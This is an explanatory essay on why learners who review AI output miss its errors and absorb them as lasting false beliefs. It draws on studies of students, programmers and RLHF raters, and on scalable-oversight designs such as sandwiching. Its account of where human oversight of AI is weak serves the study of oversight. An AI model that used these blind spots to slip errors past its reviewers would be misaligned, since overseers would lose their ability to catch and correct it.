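# Overseers who are still learning the subject, and how false beliefs picked up from AI persist

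## Checking an AI that knows more than you do

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what an AI system produces and step in when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide the work into monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means comparing the system's behaviour and outputs with a benchmark. Intervening can mean correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case or passing the decision to someone else. The researchers add that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it.

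Many of the people who check AI output are still learning the subject, and they learn part of it from the AI they are checking. When they let an error through, they may also come to believe it, and that belief may affect what they let through next time.

### Who does the checking

Gaube and colleagues use the word "oversight" only for deliberate work that an organisation assigns to particular people and trains them to do. In a wider sense, an overseer is any user, reviewer or paid rater who judges whether an AI's output is correct or acceptable. They may reject, correct or score the output. A novice overseer is still learning the subject and knows less about it than the AI does.

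Students with an AI tutor are the most familiar case. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 collection of undergraduates' exchanges, includes a message asking whether a p-value of 0.1 means failing to reject the null hypothesis, since it is above 0.05. The student wants the AI to check their reasoning, and must then decide whether to trust the check.

Junior software developers are in a similar position at work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) describe an engineer who has to learn a new code library on the job with an AI assistant. People can make AI-written code safer by testing and debugging it before release, but only if they can read the code and recognise faults, which the engineer is still learning to do. Even experienced developers take shortcuts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed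 17 of them about overseeing AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own. The developers set limits beforehand, planned jointly with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, because the code was hard to review.

Gaube and colleagues give the example of a tool that marks suspect regions on a head scan and estimates the probability of a bleed. A radiologist or emergency clinician reads the images and decides, and a senior radiologist audits the decisions. If the first reader is a trainee, they are checking the tool while still learning to read scans.

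Paid raters are the least visible group. Anthropic says in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it recruits workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Developers publish little about how they collect ratings, so outsiders can seldom tell how often these workers judge answers outside their own field.

### How ratings train models

A rating can affect more than the answer it concerns, because developers use ratings to train models. Preference training adjusts a model towards the answers that human raters prefer, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which predicts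 how much people would like an answer. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) includes this penalty in its outline of the method.

The most common way to collect preferences is to show a rater several answers, often two, and ask which is better, on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Several projects have then reduced the reply to a bare choice before training the reward model, so that a hesitant rater counts as much as a certain one. The standard reward model, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, relates choices to scores as follows:

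P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Suppose A contains an error, B is correct, and 70 per cent of raters pick A. The scores that best fit those choices put A ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and the last step of training then pushes the language model towards answers like A. Whether an answer is correct affects its score only by influencing the raters' choices. Lambert also notes that the chosen answer is often just the better of those shown, and that sometimes every answer shown is wrong.

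Developers have other sources of feedback. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution, so no rater is needed. AI models can also rate answers, sometimes against a list of written principles. Users give feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, although some companies may use it only to evaluate models, not to train them. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown, so nobody outside the companies can say how much a human rater's mistake affects a model.

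### What scalable oversight is for

Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let a weaker judge reliably evaluate a stronger AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the problem. Amodei and colleagues (2016) asked how to train a system well when people have limited attention to give to overseeing it. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) asked how to supervise systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. A novice overseer already has this second problem, however the AI compares with the best experts.

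In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) call this difficulty a potential dependency trap. People want AI most where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, but they need human judgement to be confident the AI is reliable in those areas. Proposed solutions include debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and critique, in which an AI points out flaws for the judge to consider.

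To test such methods before AI outperforms every expert, Bowman and colleagues use a design called sandwiching, from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than specialists. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the specialists, who only mark the result at the end. In Cotra's example, a group of non-clinicians tries to make a language model give only appropriate medical advice. The model has learned from a lot of medical research and a lot of outdated or debunked material, and the group must separate the two without consulting doctors or the medical literature.

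Everyday use of a chatbot is closer to what researchers call open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it prefers and the human then judges it. No opponent challenges the AI, and no specialist checks the result. *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using the more elaborate protocols in production.

### Gaps, slips and misconceptions

A student learning statistics asks an AI about a drug trial that reported p = 0.03. The AI replies that there is a 3 per cent chance the null hypothesis is true.

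The null hypothesis is usually the assumption that there is no effect, in this case that the drug makes no difference. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as far from the null hypothesis's prediction as the observed data, if that hypothesis and the test's other assumptions were all true. So p = 0.03 means that if the drug did nothing, about 3 in 100 such trials would show a difference at least this large. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) put the AI's mistake first in their list of 25 misinterpretations. They object that the calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true, so its result cannot be the probability of that hypothesis.

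An invented example shows how far a p-value can be from the probability that a drug is useless. A laboratory tests 1,000 drugs, of which 800 do nothing. About 24 of the useless ones (3 per cent) will give a p-value of 0.03 or lower by chance. If half of the 200 drugs that work also give such a value, 24 of the 124 low p-values, or 19 per cent, will belong to useless drugs. If only 500 of the drugs were useless, the figure would be 15 out of 265, or a little under 6 per cent. The figure depends on how many of the tested drugs work, which a p-value does not measure.

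This error could involve a gap, a slip or a misconception on the student's part. A gap is a missing belief, as when the student has never learned what a p-value is, and would probably admit it. A slip is a one-off mistake by someone who knows better, as when a student who can give the definition writes the wrong sentence in a hurry and corrects it on rereading. A misconception is a false belief that a person uses to explain or decide other things, so it produces errors that follow a pattern. A student with this misconception will read p = 0.40 as a 40 per cent chance that the drug does nothing, and p = 0.03 as a 97 per cent chance that it works.

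An overseer with a gap in knowledge has no view on the AI's next statement about p-values and may look the matter up. One who slipped will catch the error on a second reading. One with the misconception will confidently approve the false statement and may mark the correct definition as wrong when an AI gives it. Bowman and colleagues describe the non-experts in sandwiching as lacking some crucial skill or knowledge, which is a gap. A method that helps people with gaps may do little for people who are sure of something false.

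An AI-seeded misconception is one that a person acquired from an AI's output. The belief that a p-value gives the probability that a hypothesis is true long predates chatbots. It is an attractive mistake because, as *Design and analysis of behavioral intervention studies* points out, researchers mostly want the probability of their hypothesis given the data, whereas a p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as theirs if the null hypothesis is true. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found such misunderstandings among students, clinicians, researchers and even statistics teachers. AI systems also misinterpret p-values, and *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) gives examples of data-analysis agents reading high p-values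 as strong evidence of an effect. A student who holds the false belief may therefore have learned it from a lecturer, a textbook or an AI, and only a check of what the student believed before using the AI can show whether the AI was the source.

### The argument

The worry about novice overseers can be set out as five premises and a conclusion.

1. The overseer often knows less than the AI about the matter under review.
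2. The overseer therefore misses many of the AI's errors and defers to it.
3. Overseers often learn the errors they miss, as beliefs of their own.
4. Those beliefs outlast the AI's advice and partly survive correction.
5. The beliefs shape the overseers' later judgements, including judgements that train models.

Conclusion: oversight by learners can decay with use, and repairing the model does not repair the people.

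Each premise is an empirical claim that could be false. The first is about knowledge of a subject as a whole, since an AI that is wrong about p = 0.03 may still know far more statistics than the student. It would be false if employers and AI developers reliably sent each output to someone who knew the field better than the AI. Researchers could test the premise by having overseers and the AI answer the same questions separately. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives speed and work outside the reviewer's expertise as the two reasons why human supervision is hard to scale.

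Knowing less does not by itself mean missing the error. A learner may happen to know the one fact that matters, or may notice that two of the AI's statements conflict. The measure is the detection rate, the share of an AI's errors that an overseer notices and reports. If novices' detection rate came close to that of experts, the second premise would be false, provided that the novices did not get there by rejecting correct answers as well. (A person who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate.)

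The premise also depends on deference, which means accepting an answer because the AI gave it, with no independent reason to believe it. Recchia and colleagues describe a simple policy of this kind, in which a person answers when they know and otherwise goes with the AI. Someone who follows it can outscore both the AI and their own unaided performance, but will catch no errors in the parts of the subject they don't know. If overseers were instead weighing the AI's reasons and finding them convincing, they would still miss errors, but deference would not be the explanation, and warning them not to trust the AI would be the wrong remedy.

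Accepting a statement is also different from coming to believe it. A student can paste the AI's sentence into an assignment and forget it by evening. Shen and Tamkin hypothesise that having an AI generate code is a shortcut to finishing the task without a pronounced learning stage. If users learned nothing at all this way, that would count against the third premise, because they would be left with a gap in their knowledge rather than a false belief. The premise would be refuted if people who had accepted an AI's error later did no worse on that point, working alone, than similar people who had never seen it. The comparison group is needed because many people make errors such as misreading p-values without any help from an AI.

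The fourth premise is that the false beliefs persist, both over time and after correction. Psychologists call the effect of false information on reasoning after it has been corrected the continued influence effect. In a refutation, the most thorough kind of correction, people are told which claim is false, why it is false and what is true instead. The premise would be wrong, and the problem much smaller, if the false beliefs faded within days of the last conversation with the AI, or if a short notice of the error was enough to make people reason as well as those who had never seen the false claim.

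The fifth premise depends on misconceptions causing consistent errors. If each of 100 raters independently has a one-in-ten chance of misjudging a question, the majority will almost always be right. But if 60 of the 100 share a misconception and rate by it, the majority will be wrong whenever the question comes up, and hiring more raters from the same population will not help. The premise would fail if people judged answers on grounds that their false beliefs did not affect, such as clarity or a source they had looked up. Its claim about training would fail if developers filtered out the affected ratings or relied on automatic checks for those questions.

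Overseeing an AI depends on knowing better than it does on the particular points where it is wrong. Someone who learned a subject perfectly, but entirely from one AI, would share all of its errors and detect none of them, however well they did in an ordinary exam. People who learn from an AI that is right most of the time still pick up far more truths than falsehoods, so their general competence should rise. This may improve their oversight if they also learn from textbooks, colleagues or experience. Whether a real learner's oversight improves or decays therefore depends on how much they learn from other sources, and on whether those sources cover the points on which the AI is mistaken.

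The conclusion's claim about decay needs all five premises, and without the fourth the decay would be temporary. Its claim about repair needs only the third and fourth, so it could still hold if one of the others were false. If the developer corrects the model, a new student who asks about p = 0.03 will get the right definition, but a student who asked last year will still believe the old one and have no reason to ask again.

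## What beginners catch and miss when an AI is wrong

*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people learning statistics catch a chatbot's mistakes. The researchers built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make factual errors on the topic each person was studying. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems in a set-up like an online course and could ask the chatbot for help. They also had an online textbook and could search the web. A button under each of the chatbot's answers let them report a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports.

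Learners had, on average, about a 15 per cent chance of successfully reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Participants who encountered errors got 25 to 30 per cent of the affected practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 per cent for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

Most of the set-up made errors easier to catch than they are in ordinary use. A student at home isn't told to look for mistakes or paid for finding them. But the researchers chose the errors, and the mistakes a current chatbot makes by itself may be rarer or of a different kind. If they are rarer, people will probably be less alert to them.

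The design has other limits. It was a quasi-experiment, meaning that participants were not fully randomly assigned to groups, so some of the difference in accuracy could reflect who was in each group. The researchers used statistical methods for causal inference to reduce that risk. A participant who distrusted an answer and ignored it, but never pressed the button to report it, would also count as having missed the error. If many people had done this, however, accuracy would not have fallen by half. And because participants solved the problems during the lesson, their answers show that they used the false information, but not whether they still believed it a week later.

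People with less experience of chatbots, and people whose first language was not English, reported fewer of the AI's errors. Accuracy on the practice problems fell most among women and among those who already knew the least about statistics. Undetected errors also lowered participants' self-efficacy, their belief in their ability to do the subject.

A result from graded coursework makes it less likely that these learners simply weren't looking hard enough. *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations* (Dang and Nguyen, 2025) describes a compulsory second-year econometrics course at a British business school, where one question asked students to identify the errors in answers from ChatGPT-3.5. The 211 students knew there were errors and that marks depended on finding them. About 20 per cent succeeded. (One sentence in the paper gives 20 per cent as the share who failed, but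 the researchers later told a random half of the students they surveyed that only a minority had succeeded.) The subject, the model and the marking all differed from those in the chatbot experiment, so the two figures may be similar by coincidence. Still, both are low, and both come from people who had a reason to look for errors.

### Checking only what looks wrong

Participants could have caught the chatbot's errors in the statistics lesson by using the textbook or the search engine, but they had to decide when to check. Some checked only when an answer clashed with what they already knew. Li told Stevens News that this approach "may not work for those with little or incorrect prior knowledge".

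In the earlier example of the false reading of p = 0.03, students who don't know the definition or already hold the misconception see no conflict and move on. Only students who know the right definition, and so need the textbook least, open it to check.

Learners who check an AI's answer only when it conflicts with what they already know can catch errors only on points they already know. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 errors and a learner already knows the truth on 20 of those points. Even if the learner investigates every conflict and always reaches the right conclusion, they will catch 20 errors. A learner who knew nothing about the subject but looked up every third answer, whether or not it seemed wrong, would catch about 33, provided the textbook settled each question. Random checks take time, since most of the answers looked up will be correct, but they don't require already knowing the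 subject.

Beginners can probably catch a smaller share of an AI's errors in practice than their exam scores would suggest, because people mostly ask a chatbot about things they don't know. Someone who could answer half the questions in a statistics exam might already know the answers to far fewer than half the questions they ask a chatbot.

A student who holds a misconception will misdirect their checking towards correct answers that contradict it. Checking may correct the misconception, but people often look for evidence that supports what they already believe.

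Another reason some participants didn't check was that they thought the chatbot knew better, especially when the topic was new to them. Those who trusted it less reported its errors correctly more often. Li attributes part of the trust to how fluent and confident the answers sound. In a later experiment, reported in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that shorter answers helped learners spot errors of logic. They also found that constant expressions of uncertainty made learners adopt fewer wrong answers but had mixed effects on learning.

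### A little knowledge and a lot of confidence

Learners who knew how many errors they were missing could compensate by checking more, but beginners tend to become overconfident quickly. In *Overconfidence among beginners*, Sanchez and Dunning (2018) ran four studies in which people learned to make judgements from uncertain clues, for example by diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from a patient's symptoms. Participants did not start out overconfident, but after a few cases their confidence rose well above their accuracy. The researchers traced this to the error-filled theories participants had formed from those first cases. As further cases tested these theories, confidence levelled off for a time while accuracy slowly improved, and then confidence began to rise again. In two further studies of financial literacy, young adults' ratings of their own knowledge similarly rose sharply while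 their actual knowledge grew slowly.

For an overseer, this confidence matters most if it stops people from looking things up. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, Hong, Son and Kim (2026) had 86 American undergraduates diagnose hypothetical patients. One group had no medical material, another studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes, and a third kept the sheet throughout. Overconfidence was average confidence minus the percentage of correct diagnoses. After seeing a patient's first symptoms, the five-minute group was overconfident by 26 points, compared with 12 for the group with no sheet and 6 for the group that kept it.

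In a second experiment, the same students could ask for more symptoms before settling on a diagnosis. The five-minute group asked less often, by 15 percentage points compared with students who had no sheet and by 22 points compared with those who kept it. Accuracy hardly differed between the groups this time, so the five-minute group was more overconfident because its members felt surer.

Reading a chatbot's short explanation and then judging its next answer is a lot like studying a sheet for five minutes, so these results suggest the reader might be less inclined to check that answer than someone who had read nothing. However, nobody in these experiments used an AI, and the students who kept the sheet had a reference at hand, which is different from expertise.

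Clinicians can be overconfident about statistics despite their professional training. In *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, a survey that asked about p-values and vaccine efficacy, average confidence was above 50 out of 100 among participants who judged only 3 of 12 claims correctly, and it reached 80 among those who judged 7 correctly. Feedback does not always cure overconfidence either. *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, cites research by Heck and colleagues (2025) in which tournament chess players remained overconfident despite years of precise public feedback on their play.

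### Asking ten learners instead of one

If one learner catches 15 per cent of errors, an obvious remedy is to ask several. Suppose each of ten learners has a 15 per cent chance of catching a given error, and that their chances are independent, so that one person's miss tells us nothing about the next person's. The probability that all ten miss it is

0.85^10 ≈ 0.20

At least one of them will therefore catch the error about 80 per cent of the time. Raising that to 95 per cent would take 19 such learners.

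This works only if a single report is enough to trigger a proper check. On average only one or two of the ten will object, and the chance that six or more catch the same error is about 1 in 700, so a majority vote would almost always accept the AI's answer. But acting on every report also means checking many correct answers. If each learner wrongly reports 5 per cent of correct answers (an invented figure), the ten together will flag about 40 per cent of them.

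Independence is the weak point in the calculation. Learners miss errors for shared reasons. They may have read the same introductory chapter, hold the same common misconception or find the same fluent paragraph convincing. Suppose that half of an AI's errors are fairly visible, so that each learner has a 28 per cent chance of catching them, and half are well hidden, with a 2 per cent chance. The average is still 15 per cent. But all ten learners will now miss

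½ × 0.72^10 + ½ × 0.98^10 ≈ 0.43

of the errors, more than twice as many as before. Nearly all of those will be hidden ones. A hundred learners with independent chances of 15 per cent would miss almost nothing, whereas a hundred learners facing this mixture would still miss nearly 7 per cent of the errors.

Differences between the learners have the opposite effect. Suppose nine of the ten each catch 10 per cent of errors and the tenth, who learned the subject from other sources, catches 60 per cent. The average is again 15 per cent, but if their chances are independent, the ten together miss about 15 per cent of errors instead of 20. The gain would be larger if the tenth person were good at catching the errors the others cannot see. An organisation that relies on novices would therefore do better to hire reviewers who learned the subject from different sources than to hire more from the same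 course.

### When beginners do well

Beginners look far more capable when they are told there is an error. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students on an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. The students described a program in plain English, an AI model wrote the code, and the platform ran it against hidden tests. Whenever the code passed, the platform had the model add a small bug, then confirmed that the altered program still ran but failed a test. One bug counted every negative number twice, and another started a loop one place past the end of a list.

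When the first code students saw contained a planted bug, their next step solved the problem 90 per cent of the time. That figure includes students who asked the AI to try again, and the researchers counted a new attempt as a success if the model's code was right before the software planted another bug in it. The results of students who went straight to editing the code are better evidence of skill. They succeeded 92 per cent of the time, typically by changing about four characters. When the fault had arisen naturally, often because the student's description of the task was unclear, 63 per cent of those who edited first succeeded.

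These students knew that the code was wrong, because their instructor had warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes and the platform showed them which test had failed. They only had to find and repair the fault. Their results are not directly comparable with the 15 per cent in the statistics lesson, since the subjects and the errors were different. Still, the contrast suggests that beginners can often fix an error once something has exposed it, and that noticing the error is harder than fixing it.

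The second premise of the argument is therefore weaker where automatic tests exist. But tests catch only the errors someone thought to test for, so the experienced developers in the last section who took passing tests as a guarantee were still exposed to other errors. Automatic tests also don't catch a chatbot's wrong definition of a p-value.

A general warning helps much less than a failed test. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) reports an experiment with 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo, who solved equations with a cartoon fox tutor called Maddox. Some pupils saw a message that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The rest saw a message asking them only to read the guidance carefully. Curiously, pupils who had read the warning asked Maddox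 for more hints, 1.09 per step against 0.75, but they did not differ significantly from the others in error rate or time taken. All of Maddox's hints were correct, so the experiment could not show whether the warning helps anyone spot a false one.

### Learning from feedback that is wrong

*When LLMs Hallucinate*, by Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, reports the result that fits the worry least well. It comes from the same 2025 conference as the study of the statistics chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, all of which worked on twelve mathematics problems. One group received accurate AI-written feedback, one received feedback with errors in half of the messages, one received feedback with errors in every message, and one received no feedback. The researchers measured learning by asking the same questions before and after.

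Learners whose feedback was always wrong and learners whose feedback was always right both improved significantly, and both improved more than learners who had no feedback. If people simply absorbed false information, the group that received only wrong feedback should have done worst.

Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the inaccuracies and spent more time on the feedback, which made them think harder. Several of their measurements fit this explanation. Learners who got errors in every message took longer and reported more confusion than those who got no feedback. Learners also rated feedback with more errors as less accurate, and those who already knew more mathematics were better at recognising the bad feedback. The published summary contradicts itself on whether learners found the erroneous feedback more or less useful, so that result can't be used as evidence.

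Educational research offers some support for this explanation. Nagashima and colleagues cite work on erroneous examples, in which students study and correct wrong solutions and understand the material better than they would from correct solutions alone. However, students in these exercises usually know that the solution is wrong, as the Auckland programmers did when they saw a failed test.

Learners can also test a message about mathematics by working through the problem, which they can't do with a definition in statistics. And a message with an error in one step may still remind the reader of the right method. Steinbach and colleagues report no significant gain for the group with errors in half of its messages, which is the closest to everyday use, where a chatbot is right much of the time. This fits the idea that people notice constant error more readily than occasional error, though it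 doesn't show that half-wrong feedback is worse than wholly wrong feedback.

The direction of the error probably matters too. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a paper on AI feedback in statistics teaching, cites earlier research which found that feedback calling a wrong answer right is harder for students to detect than the reverse, and does them more harm. A student told that a correct answer is wrong will often recheck the work and may discover the truth, while one told that a wrong answer is correct has no reason to look again.

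Together, these results suggest that beginners catch an AI's errors when the errors are frequent, when a test exposes them, or when beginners can work out the answer themselves. They tend to miss errors that are occasional, plausible and about something they have no independent knowledge of. An AI that improves will make fewer errors, but the ones that remain may be of this second kind.

### Whether overseers learn on the job

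If novices learned the subject by working with an AI, their low rate of catching its errors would matter mainly in their first months, when employers could supervise them more closely.

Shen and Tamkin tested how much people learn this way. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The research was part of an Anthropic fellowship programme. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant that saw their code and could write a correct solution on request. Everyone had 35 minutes to complete two tasks, such as writing a timer that ticks while other functions run, and then took a quiz without AI.

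The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent, a gap of 17 percentage points. (The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points.) The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which test finding and diagnosing errors in code, and smallest on questions about reading code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which may be how they learned to debug. The breakdown by type of question was exploratory, so it is less certain than the overall gap. If it holds up, AI help set these programmers back most in debugging, the skill that an overseer of AI-written code needs.

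How people used the assistant made a large difference. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group into six patterns:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it debug or verify their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
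| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked the AI to check their work scored lowest, and they had the AI overseeing them rather than the other way around. The highest scorers behaved much like those who handed everything over to the AI, except that they asked follow-up questions afterwards. But that top score is the average of only two people. Participants also chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been the ones who chose to ask for explanations.

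Telling people not to use AI doesn't reliably stop them. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, with stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check the screen recordings.

A logic-puzzle experiment helps separate how often people ask for help from how much thinking they do themselves. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people arrange six objects in the one order that satisfied five rules. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. In the middle period, some had no help. Others could click an "AI help" button, which revealed the correct place of one object but deducted a small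 number of points. The deduction was smaller for some participants than for others, to vary how often they asked. The AI was simulated and always right.

People in all three groups tended to improve, but those with cheap help improved least. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.32, compared with 1.66 for people with expensive help and 1.95 for those with none. The evidence for this difference is weak, because a gap that size could fairly easily arise by chance. In the final period all three groups were about equally accurate, but people who previously had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who previously had none.

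The share of time people spent working on a puzzle before asking for help in the middle period predicted how much their skill improved, but the number of requests did not. Each extra minute of independent work, out of the 20, was associated with about 1.5 per cent higher accuracy and 2.5 per cent faster answers in the final period. This correlation is modest, and it may not be causal because participants chose how long to work alone.

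Wu and colleagues also found that people's performance with AI help overstated how well they would do without it. An employer who promotes reviewers based on their AI-assisted work could likewise overestimate how well they would review alone.

### Ways of using AI that preserve learning

Other experiments, many of them collected in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), show that access to AI can improve learning as well as harm it. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students, a plain GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48 per cent but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17 per cent. Students who used a version that gave hints instead of solutions did even better in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam.

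In Contractor and Reyes's trial of 211 people, those given access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a supervised test taken without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their advantage once they no longer had it. In experiments with 1,222 participants, Liu and colleagues found harm on average, mostly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

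In the uses that preserve learning, therefore, the learner makes an attempt before asking, asks for a hint or an explanation, or has the AI comment on work they have already done. Fan also describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic conversation. They did the talking while the AI assessed and guided them, and their skills improved by almost one standard deviation. Making the task harder is not enough by itself. In another trial, students whose feedback only prompted them to reflect were much less likely to revise their work than students who received specific directions.

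Fan is careful about the cause. It is plausible that doing the thinking produces the learning, and the pattern across the studies supports this. But the trials do not prove it, because researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of tutor, not to different amounts of thinking.

Learners also may not use a helpful design as its makers intend. *Rethinking Scaffolding* (2026) criticises tests of educational chatbots for assuming that students will use the guided help they are offered. A student who wants the answer can ask for it directly, and a junior employee with a deadline has good reason to do the same.

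The coding and puzzle experiments measured what people learn from good help. The coding assistant could write correct solutions to both tasks, and the puzzle assistant never made a mistake. Low scores afterwards therefore mostly reflect gaps in knowledge, and are little evidence of whether people would have picked up false beliefs from an assistant that was sometimes wrong. The results do undermine the hope that overseers will become competent just by working alongside an AI, because people can finish the work without gaining the knowledge they would need to catch the AI's mistakes.

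Longer experience with a chatbot does not necessarily make people better at spotting errors themselves. The MIT Media Lab describes a four-week experiment in which people judged whether news items were true, with and without a chatbot's help. The chatbot often led them to the right answer on the item they were discussing, but by the fourth week they were doing worse at judging new items on their own.

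## Deferring to the AI and checking it

People can score well with an AI's help without being able to judge its answers. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 75 right. One reviewer accepts every answer. Another examines each answer, accepts 60 of the 75 correct ones and overturns 15 of the 25 wrong ones. Both score 75, but only the second reviewer caught any of the AI's errors.

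Research on detection tasks separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell right answers from wrong ones, from response bias, which is their general tendency to accept or reject answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies this distinction to AI systems that oversee other AI systems, and cites decades of findings that decision aids can shift people's bias without changing their sensitivity. If most of an AI's answers are right, anything that makes reviewers more accepting will tend to raise their scores, even if they are no better at spotting errors. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates how often people follow an AI's recommendation from how well they distinguish the cases in front of them.

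### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

Many people probably do something between the two reviewers: they answer when they know and otherwise go with the AI. The accuracy of a person and an AI working this way is

team accuracy = a + m

where *a* is the share of questions the AI gets right, and *m* is the share on which the person knows the answer and the AI is wrong. What the person knows about the other questions adds nothing, because the AI was right anyway.

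Suppose an AI is right 75 per cent of the time and a person knows the answers to 30 per cent of the questions. If the person's knowledge is independent of the AI's errors, they will also know the answers to 30 per cent of the questions the AI gets wrong. Then *m* is 0.30 × 0.25, or 7.5 per cent, and the team scores 82.5 per cent. With an AI that is right 98 per cent of the time, *m* is only 0.6 per cent and the team scores 98.6 per cent. If the AI knows everything the person knows, *m* is zero and the team scores no higher than the AI alone.

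The formula holds only if people are right whenever they think they know the answer, which is doubtful for novices. If the same person is also sure of something false on 2 per cent of the questions, the team with the weaker AI loses 1.5 points but still scores 81 per cent. The team with the stronger AI loses almost 2 points and scores 96.6 per cent, which is worse than the AI alone. Overruling the AI helps only if people are right more often than the AI on the questions where they feel sure. This person is right on 30 of every 32 such questions, or 94 per cent, which is good enough to overrule the weaker AI but not the stronger one.

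Assuming that the human and the AI make independent errors is also generous. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that a team that decides by its members' confidence can beat its better member only if their errors are not too correlated, and that this limit falls as the members become more accurate. The correlation must be below 0.8 if both members are right 80 per cent of the time, and close to zero if both are nearly perfect. The paper's example is two radiologists who trained at the same institution and share its rules of thumb, so they probably gain nothing by combining their opinions.

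*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when people overlook this kind of overlap. A person and an AI both draw on a common pool of information, and the overlap is the fraction of the AI's information that adds nothing to what the person already knows. People tend to treat the AI's advice as independent of their own information, so they count the shared part twice. When the overlap is low, advice helps even people who make this mistake. When it is high, a person with advice is never the best option. While the AI is weak, the person does better without its advice, and once it is strong, the AI alone does better than the person with advice. Whatever the overlap, the AI eventually does best alone if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it.

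Learners who get their knowledge from an AI hold beliefs that overlap heavily with its answers, almost by definition. Suppose a student learns a point on Monday from an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, and on Friday the same AI gives the same answer to a question the student is reviewing. If the student began with even odds, one answer from the AI justifies odds of 4 to 1 that the point is correct. A student who counts Monday's lesson and Friday's answer as separate sources will reach 16 to 1, or 94 per cent, although the repetition may have added no evidence.

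### A promising experiment from 2022

An early experiment seemed to show that people could do much better than this. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues gave participants four-choice questions from two sets, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU contains exam questions ranging from high-school to professional level. QuALITY asks about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. They could question a language model however they liked, and they also answered a separate set of questions without it.

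| Average accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked once | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
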